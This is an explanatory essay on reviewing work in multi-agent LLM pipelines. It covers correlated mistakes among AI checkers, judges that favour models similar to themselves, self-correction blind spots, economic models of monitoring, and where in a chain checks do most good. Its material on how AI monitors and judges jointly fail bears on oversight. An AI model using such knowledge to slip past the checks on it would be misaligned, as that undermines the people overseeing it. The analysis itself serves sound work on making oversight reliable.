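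The shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that parts of the problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

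Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The original conclusion covered only one short program. It was that extra versions might be less reliable than would be expected if they failed independently, not that they were useless.

The shared faults did not appear in every program, either. If another programmer from the group, picked at random, had reviewed one of the four programs with the cosine fault, the chance that the reviewer had made the same mistake would have been only 3 in 26, or about 12%.

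### Reading the code and running it

Checkers that work by different methods may find different errors difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to deliberately different methods. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties of an error under two methods, then

chance that both miss = (average of θ₁ × average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

The covariance is positive if errors that are hard to find with one method tend to be hard to find with the other. If it is negative, the two checkers do better than independent ones would.

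Suppose half of a program's errors are visible in the code and the other half appear mainly when someone uses the program. A reviewer who reads the code misses 5% of the first half and 35% of the second. A tester who runs the program has the opposite rates, so each misses 20% overall. If misses are independent within each half, two code readers both miss 6.25% of errors, but a reader and a tester both miss only 1.75%. Two checkers whose misses were independent across all errors would both miss 4%.

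Factory's reviewer and tester divide the checking in this way. This may work well for correcting errors, though it ranks poorly for deterrence under Winter's formula. Luan's figures don't show how often the two agents miss the same errors, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide different methods among the versions in certain systems that work as long as one version does. A pipeline in which a single objection stops an error is similar. For systems in which two out of three versions must be right, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody could verify in practice.

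Improving the checkers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If an operator tuned every reviewer on the same list of past bugs, the reviewers might all get better at finding those bugs but stay weak on the rest. Knight and Leveson guarded against a similar problem by giving each program a different set of acceptance tests.

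### Wrong answers in common

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. On one, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random from the three wrong options. On the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance.

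Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. But two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the writer's will approve any mistake they both make. Suppose both are wrong on 15 questions out of 100. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the checker approves nine wrong answers. If they do so on 33%, it approves five. Kim and colleagues found this bias when they used one model's answers to mark other models. The marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated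 the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

They also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of this agreement was error. But if one model wrongly rejected an applicant, the other 19 firms would be less likely to correct the mistake than 19 firms judging independently.

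*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Nine models judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and how similar each pair of models was, after subtracting the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

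All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model got 51% correct on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explained little of the trend. The models in these two studies are old, so the exact rates may have changed. But if the trend has continued, newer checkers will miss fewer errors but have more of their misses in common.

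### When every model is wrong

Comparing checkers in pairs isn't enough to show what a larger group will miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that groups can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, yet differ in how often all their members fail together.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of error, and two pipelines that each have checkers A, B and C:

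| Kind of error | Checkers that miss it, pipeline 1 | Checkers that miss it, pipeline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both pipelines, each checker misses half of the errors, and a quarter of the errors get past both checkers in any pair. But a quarter get past all three checkers in the first pipeline, and none do in the second.

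Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. On programming tasks, all the models Chen compared failed together 7.9% of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had earlier found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong.

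Some of these may not be real failures. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, which looks the same as a shared blind spot. Farrag's audit of programming problems, described earlier, found many faulty labels of this kind.

If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. Reaching that limit is difficult. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one model was right 96.7% of the time. Chen tried four ways of choosing a model for each question, and none reliably beat using the best model throughout. A coding pipeline has an advantage because it can often run a test to find out which of two disagreeing agents is right.

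Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same problem as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose mistakes have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. According to the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6.

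The majority verdict of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated vote counting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

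Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other. In many of the errors that all nine judges made, they labelled a pair a contradiction when the majority did not. The models may have shared a broader definition of contradiction, more than an inability to read the sentences. Reviewers could share a similar bias when judging whether code is readable, but whether a program crashes is less open to interpretation.

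### Checkers from different companies

An operator worried about shared mistakes might use a reviewer from another company. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used 15 open models from five families to test how much this helps. Most of their comparison used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

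Mistakes were less correlated between model families (0.26) than within them (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%). With a second kind of probe, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%). The difference was still small without the two families that had only one model each.

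Their formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim explains why. If the checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this rate to 8.2%. Halving each checker's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 4.2%.

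An operator choosing between an accurate reviewer and one from a different company should therefore usually prefer the accurate one. Tanveer's success with a reviewer from another model family doesn't contradict this, because that reviewer may also have judged solutions more accurately.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

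On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Contradictions alone were enough to prove error rates of 2% to 11%. They couldn't reveal cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers are consistent.

An operator could test reviewers for shared mistakes by asking each one, in separate runs, whether a change is safe to release and whether it contains a bug that should block the release. If two reviewers both answer yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake. But two reviewers that confidently misjudge the change in the same way will pass the test.

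### A model checking its own work

The checker most similar to a model is the model itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models responded to an error in their own output and to the same error when it seemed to come from someone else. On average, the models had a blind spot of 64.5%, which means roughly that they failed to correct almost two-thirds of the errors in their own output that they would have corrected in someone else's.

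The models were evidently able to correct these errors. They produced far more words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "but", when the error appeared to come from outside. Many of them also found the mistake in their own output when "Wait" was added to the end of it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would bring the average down to about 7%.

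This kind of blind spot is a reason to use a separate reviewer, even one that runs on the same model as the writer. The reviewer receives the work as somebody else's, so it should find errors the writer would have missed. A reviewer on the same model won't find errors caused by gaps or mistakes in what the model learned, because it has the same ones.

Self-preference can also weaken the review. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models gave their own output higher marks than it deserved. Their own results suggest that judges also favour any model that makes similar mistakes, so the intended fix of using a different model as the judge may not be enough. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise its own style, because a judge that treats a false statement as true will mark it as correct whoever wrote it.

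Sharing the builder's context with the reviewer can also lead to what Pang and colleagues call "correlated review". Factory gives its reviewers the builder's trajectory, which shows whether the builder ran the tests but may also pass on its mistaken assumptions. One solution would be for the reviewer to judge the code first and read the trajectory afterwards.

### Dividing monitors among workers

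Economists have also studied how to use monitors whose mistakes are correlated. In the main example in *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv, 2002), an employer has two workers and two monitors. Each monitor can observe one worker twice or both workers once. The monitors are honest, but their observations contain random errors. Because the workers dislike risk, the employer has to pay them more if the errors make their bonuses less predictable.

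Suppose each observation has an error with a variance of 100. A monitor whose measurements are all too high or all too low makes errors with a positive covariance, say 50. A monitor who divides the credit for a joint product makes errors with a negative covariance, say −50, because overstating one worker's share understates the other's. The extra pay is then proportional to these numbers:

| Arrangement | Covariance of 50 | Covariance of −50 |
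|---|---|---|
| Each monitor observes one worker twice | 150 | 50 |
| Each monitor observes both workers | 75 | 75 |
| Each monitor observes both but reports only a total | 300 | 100 |

If a monitor's errors have positive covariance, the employer does better when each monitor observes each of the two workers once. The employer can then compare the workers to cancel out a monitor's general strictness. If the covariance is negative, each monitor should observe one worker twice, because the monitor's errors tend to offset each other. If each monitor reports only a total, the employer can't compare the workers, so one monitor per worker is always better.

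A model that is strict about one writer's code will probably be strict about another's, so an operator who wants to compare two writers should have each reviewer assess both, and should keep the separate verdicts instead of a single score for the batch. Baldenius and colleagues show that if different monitors' observations of one worker are also correlated, as they would be if the reviewers shared some mistakes, the size of the saving changes but the choice between the first two arrangements stays the same.

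If two reviewers are about equally good, it also makes sense for finding errors to have each check every piece of work once, rather than have one check it twice. However, comparing writers can't reveal a bug that both reviewers missed. An employer setting bonuses needs only an accurate measure of each worker's performance, but a pipeline's operator also needs someone to find the specific mistake.

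### Whether a checker should resemble the writer

Kandel and Lazear argued that partners should be alike, because people most accurately judge work that resembles their own. An accountant can probably tell whether another accountant's audit was careful, while an engineer might not know how long it should have taken. In Ichihashi and colleagues' model, it is similarly easier to compare workers whose tasks are close together, although the team then learns less.

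Those arguments are about judging effort, which is easier when the checker is similar to the person being checked. Similarity also helps a checker notice slips, such as the wrong variable name in one of Knight and Leveson's programs. But a colleague with the same training is more likely to have the same misconceptions, and would approve the comparison of cosines because they would have written it that way too.

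The better choice depends on how many of the writer's errors come from misconceptions that a similar checker shares. Call this share b, and suppose the similar checker misses all of those errors and a share s of the others. A different kind of checker misses a share d of all errors. The similar checker lets through b + (1 − b)s, so it is better if

b < (d − s)/(1 − s).

If s is 10% and d is 25%, the similar checker is better as long as shared misconceptions cause fewer than one in six of the writer's errors.

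The choice changes when the operator adds a second checker. Suppose b is 10%, and the checkers' misses are independent apart from the shared misconceptions:

| Checkers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One similar | 19% |
| One different | 25% |
| Two similar | 10.9% |
| One similar, one different | 4.8% |
| One similar, one different in name only | 11.5% |

The different checker is worse on its own than another similar one, but much better as a second checker, because it can catch errors that come from the shared misconceptions. The checker in the last row also misses 25% of errors overall, but its misses include every error that comes from those misconceptions, so it is less skilled without the benefit of being different.

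Evidence on language models suggests that many reviewer models from other companies could be closer to the last row of the table than to the row above it. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families did little to reduce shared errors, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes whoever built them. A test suite, a database lookup or an agent that uses the finished application is less likely to make the same mistakes, because it can expose an error without having to recognise it in the code.

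Mixing models has some value when they are equally good. Chen found that, at matched quality, a group of models with less correlated mistakes beat a group of answers from a single model. Goel and colleagues found that when they trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had been making different mistakes.

An operator can estimate the overlap by planting errors, running every checker on all of them and counting the errors that every checker missed. The sample must be large because joint misses may be rare. Even if at least one checker caught each of 300 planted errors, the true rate of joint misses could be about 1%. The rate would probably be higher for real bugs, since the reviewers in the tests described earlier missed real bugs far more often than planted ones.

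## Where along the chain a check does most good

An operator who can add only one more reliable check, such as a human review, has to decide where in the pipeline to put it. The economic theory of incentives mostly supports putting it at the end. But checking near the beginning can be better, because errors pass from one agent to the next and are often easiest to see before other work covers them.

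### Outside checks on a chain of workers

Winter's principal learns only whether the project succeeded. In Gershkov and Winter's *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams* (2014), the principal can also buy a check on each worker. The workers act in sequence, and each has a probability q of seeing any given predecessor's effort. The principal's check has a probability π of correctly reporting whether a worker made an effort. A check with π = 1/2 is no better than tossing a coin and costs nothing. Each further improvement in accuracy costs more than the last.

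The cheapest contract pays a worker only if the project succeeds and the check doesn't report shirking. Let e be the cost of effort and P the chance of success if everyone works. Let Q be the chance if this worker shirks and the later workers respond as they see fit. The worker's average pay then has to be

πPe / (πP − (1 − π)Q).

Take the earlier example of three workers whose tasks succeed half the time without effort, with an effort cost of 1. If everyone can see all the earlier workers, one worker's shirking leads all the later ones to shirk too. Raising the accuracy of the check from 0.5 to 0.9 changes average pay as follows:

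| Worker | Q | Pay when π = 0.5 | Pay when π = 0.9 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/8 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| Third | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.94 |

The check helps most with the third worker, whose shirking nobody else would copy. If the workers couldn't see one another, Q would be 1/2 for all three, and the better check would save 0.94 on each.

The principal can also choose how accurate to make each check. Suppose accuracy π costs 2(π − ½)². With full visibility, the best accuracies are about 0.60 for the first worker, 0.68 for the second and 0.78 for the third. With no visibility, the principal would choose 0.78 for all three.

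Gershkov and Winter prove that both patterns hold generally when tasks are complementary. As workers become more likely to see one another, the principal checks every worker except the last less accurately. If the workers are alike, the principal checks later ones more closely. Peer monitoring replaces some of the outside checking even though the workers never tell the principal what they saw.

Under substitution, peer monitoring does not affect the outside checks, because a worker who sees someone shirk still wants to work. In Winter's example of substitution, the project succeeds with probability 7/12 if all three workers make an effort and 1/2 if one of them shirks. Each worker needs average pay of 7 without a useful check and 1.11 with one that is 90% accurate, regardless of what the workers can see. The saving of 5.89 is far larger than any in the table. Gershkov and Winter show that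 substitution generally calls for closer outside checks than complementarity does.

Writing and checking code may be substitutes. If they are, this theory gives an operator no reason to cut back on outside checks just because the agents in a pipeline check one another.

The principal in the model has to set the accuracy of the checks in advance and tell the workers what it is. Everyone then works, so a principal who could secretly skip the checks would save money by doing so.

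### A test in the middle

The end of the chain loses its special importance if workers can't see one another and the principal can test only groups of tasks. *Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2021) studies a principal who can run only a limited number of these tests, each of which shows whether every task in a group succeeded. The principal wants to rule out any equilibrium in which someone shirks.

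Suppose again that effort costs 1 and that a task succeeds half the time without it. In a group of three, the principal has to promise one worker 8 so that this worker will work even if the other two shirk. A second worker, who can count on the first, needs 4, and the third needs 2. The promises total 14, and each additional worker requires a promise twice as large as the largest so far.

Six workers tested as one group would cost 126. Two groups of three would cost 28, while a group of two and a group of four would cost 36. So if the workers stand in a line and the principal can add one test partway along, that test should go in the middle.

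The best place to test changes if some workers are harder to motivate. If effort costs 3 for each of the first three workers and 1 for each of the rest, testing after the second worker costs 52, while testing after the third costs 56. Halac and colleagues find that workers with a higher cost of effort tend to be in smaller groups when each group must consist of neighbours in the line.

A test in the middle of a pipeline also makes faults easier to locate. If the operator of a six-stage pipeline tests only the finished product and it fails, the fault could lie in any stage. If the work passed a reliable test after the third stage, the operator can start by looking at the last three.

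### Errors that later agents inherit

In Winter's chain, each worker needs to see only the previous worker, because shirking spreads from one worker to the next and each can see it happen. An error may spread without being visible. If an analyst agent calculates correctly from a wrong figure, the calculation looks sound, and the next agent may have no reason to question it.

Suppose four agents work in sequence, and each of the last three checks the work it receives. Each checker catches 80% of the errors the previous agent made but only 20% of those that agent inherited. An error by the first agent then gets past all three checks 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% of the time. If every checker could see the first agent's work and catch 80% of the errors in it, the error would survive only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Giving only the last checker access to that work would reduce the rate from 12.8% to 3.2%.

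*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how errors spread through groups of AI agents. The researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions. In chains, the share of agents that adopted the error rose with each step.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model what happens when each agent checks only its input. Let g be the chance that an agent makes a new error, ρ the share of inherited errors that it catches, and m the share of outputs that are wrong at one stage. At the next stage, the share is

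g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m.

If each agent has a 10% chance of introducing an error and nobody checks anything, 34% of outputs are wrong after four stages and 65% after ten. If each agent also catches 80% of the errors it inherits, the share of wrong outputs levels off at about 12%, or at about 36% if each catches only 20%.

Even perfect input checks would leave 10% of the final outputs wrong, because no later agent examines the last agent's work. Only a check on the final output can catch those errors. Incentive theory also supports checking the last worker closely, though for a different reason.

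Anand and Singh treat each output as either right or wrong and assume that agents' errors are independent. Their simulations test the mathematics, not real pipelines. If the agents shared blind spots, more errors would get past the input checks and build up.

Finding an error also doesn't always show where it began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that when a checker goes through a model's reasoning in order, the first step it rejects may only expose an earlier mistake. In a pipeline, an implausible conclusion might come from a wrong figure three stages back. Asking the writer to rewrite the conclusion would not correct the figure.

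### Wrong figures in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how errors become harder to detect in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent took figures from company filings. An analyst used them to calculate changes and ratios, and a writer turned the analysis into prose. The last agent, a reviewer, could check whether the report was consistent but couldn't see the filings.

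Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40%. They then tried two methods of detecting the errors at every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without knowing the correct figures, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference figures. The share of errors that each method detected was as follows:

| Output examined | GPT-4o | Comparison with reference figures |
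|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Detection fell most when raw figures became calculations, and again when the calculations became prose. It hardly fell at the review stage, because the reviewer changed little.

Without the correct figures, a model has to judge whether a number is plausible. In the researcher's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98% of the altered percentages but only 70% of the altered dollar amounts. A large company could plausibly have costs of either $63 billion or $71 billion, so a checker needs the filing to identify the correct figure.

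Singh and Pawar also compared different places to check. Without any checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived in the final report. With a check at the end, 58.4% survived, and with a check at each of the three handoffs, 16.2% did. The first handoff check caught 75.4% of the errors, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%.

The researchers conclude that when to check matters more than whether to check. But their final check could only detect errors, not get them corrected, so its small advantage over no check was probably chance. A final check that could send the report back might have done much better, because in the first experiment the comparison program still found about two-thirds of the errors in the reviewer's output.

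The last handoff check caught over 40% of the errors still present when it ran. This was only 10.7% of all the planted errors, because the earlier checks had already removed most of them, leaving 24.6%. They also infer from the 10.7% figure that nearly 90% of the errors are beyond recovery by that point, but this counts the errors already removed as unrecoverable.

The design also favoured early checks because Singh and Pawar planted every error in the first agent's output. A check at the first handoff can't catch a mistake that the analyst or the writer makes later. The handoff checks also had the reference figures. An operator usually won't have a list of correct answers but could give the checker the filings.

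### False alarms and harmful repairs

With reference figures, the handoff checks raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. Repairs were less reliable. In 87 of those interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without replacing it, which left a gap in the report.

Most reviewers have no reference figures and sometimes object to good work. Each false alarm wastes time and gives the agent making the repair a chance to break something. False alarms matter more as checks accumulate, because later checkers see fewer real errors but just as much good work.

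As an invented example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Each checker catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the good ones. A repair fixes 90% of real errors but spoils 10% of the good outputs that didn't need it. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, four checks in a row have these effects:

| Check | Wrong before | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
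| First | 100 | 72 | 4.5 | 32.5 |
| Second | 32.5 | 23.4 | 4.8 | 13.9 |
| Third | 13.9 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| Fourth | 8.8 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

At the third check, only about 11 of 60 rejections catch real errors. The fourth check spoils almost as many outputs as it fixes, and no number of further checks would bring the total below about 7. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that each extra stage of checking helps less, while cost and delay keep growing.

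A similar problem can arise when one model checks and corrects its own work in a loop. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models become less able to recognise the correct answers that remain in the loop. This may be partly because the answers they readily recognise as correct leave early. An operator could limit the damage by capping the number of rounds.

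*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) describes a system in which one stage checks and corrects answers to legal questions. Correction improved the overall score in some versions of the system, but it also damaged some valid answers. In one case where it helped, the original answer based a worker's minimum probation wage on the pay for their old job, and the corrected answer used the pay for the job done during probation, as the law requires.

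Requiring more evidence before starting a repair can reduce false alarms. The system in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) repairs a draft only if its automatic checks find at least two violations, and it prompts the model to make only small local edits. Suppose a system runs 20 independent checks and each wrongly flags 1% of good drafts. Then 18% of good drafts would get at least one flag, but only 1.7% would get two or more.

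A draft with a single real violation goes uncorrected. The system also accepts any repair that isn't blank, so a bad edit could replace a good draft. Rerunning the checks on the repaired version would catch some of these bad edits.

### Failures in multi-agent systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified the failures of seven popular multi-agent systems. Problems with checking and finishing the work made up 23.5% of failures: stopping too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) and checks that reached the wrong verdict (9.1%).

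Better checks might prevent more than 23.5% of failures, because a good checker could also catch errors that began in planning or communication. But they might prevent fewer, because some of the same checking flaws appeared in runs that succeeded.

Many of the checks were superficial. Cemri and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to run a low-level check at the end, such as whether the code compiles. They redesigned ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, so that work went back for revision until it passed the reviews. Its success rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. This also gave the agents more chances to improve the work, so better checking may not explain the whole gain.

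A superficial check can also give an operator false confidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that adding monitoring without meaningful validation could make unreliable systems look trustworthy. An operator who sees three approvals might skip a human review that would have found an error.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including software engineering and financial analysis. All had the same total reasoning budget. In "independent" teams, the system combined the agents' outputs without comparing them. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated one another. In "centralised" teams, an orchestrator checked the agents' work before combining it. "Hybrid" teams had an orchestrator but also let agents talk to one another.

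| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The amplification figures, including the 17 for independent teams, estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the record of each run, rather than how often teams failed. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, on 63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4%. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

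An orchestrator that checks work before combining it may therefore limit the spread of errors, but on average the centralised teams did no better than a single agent with the same budget. Results differed greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could study different sources in parallel, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while every kind of team did worse, with success rates between 17.0% and 34.6%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

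None of these teams was a pure chain, and newer models now outperform the ones in the study. Still, the Minecraft results suggest that dividing a sequential task among agents to create places for checks can hurt performance more than the checks help it. An operator could instead leave the task with one agent and check its finished work.

### Early, late or against the original task

Suppose four agents work in sequence without checking one another, and the operator can add one check. Against the work of the agent just before it, the check catches 80% of that agent's errors and 20% of older ones. If the checker can also compare the final output with the original task and sources, suppose it catches 80% of all errors. For 40 errors in total, the numbers caught would be:

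| Position of the check | Each agent makes 10 errors | First agent makes 25, the others 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| After the first agent | 8 | 20 |
| At the end, without the original task | 14 | 11 |
| At the end, with the original task | 32 | 32 |

Without access to the original task, the early check does more good than the late one only if the first agent makes more than twice as many errors as each of the others. This is the main reason not to generalise from Singh and Pawar's experiment.

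*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. An operator with a fixed number of equally good checkers should place them where agents make the most errors per step. In that model, errors become more likely as an agent's run gets longer, so the best places are late in a single agent's run or at the end of each agent's part of a divided task. The paper also suggests that a checker with a fresh context will do better at a handoff than an agent checking itself midway, but calls this "plausible and not established".

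Counting errors leaves out the work of fixing them. Correcting a first-stage error immediately means redoing one stage, while finding it at the end may mean redoing all four. In the right-hand column of the table, the early check finds 20 first-stage errors and could save 60 stages of work compared with finding them at the end. False alarms also waste less work early on, because there is less to repeat.

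Early checks are therefore most valuable for plans, source data and anything else that every later agent relies on. In Missions, for example, if one of the orchestrator's testable statements misrepresents what the user wants, the writers may build the wrong thing and the checkers may approve it. The user is the best person to catch this, and reading a list of statements takes less time than rebuilding an application.

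A late check is better for faults that appear only when the parts run together, and for errors that the last agents introduce. It also makes sense just before an irreversible action, such as deleting data. But it needs a way to send work back to the stage where the error began. Otherwise, like Singh and Pawar's final check, it can find problems without improving the result.

In the table, comparing the result with the original task catches the most errors, but 80% is probably optimistic for old errors. Even with reference figures, Singh and Pawar's program detected fewer errors at the end of the chain than at the start. Reading the sources as well as the output also takes a checker more time. One compromise is to keep a reference to the source beside each important figure or requirement as it moves down the chain, so that a later checker can look up the source without repeating the research.
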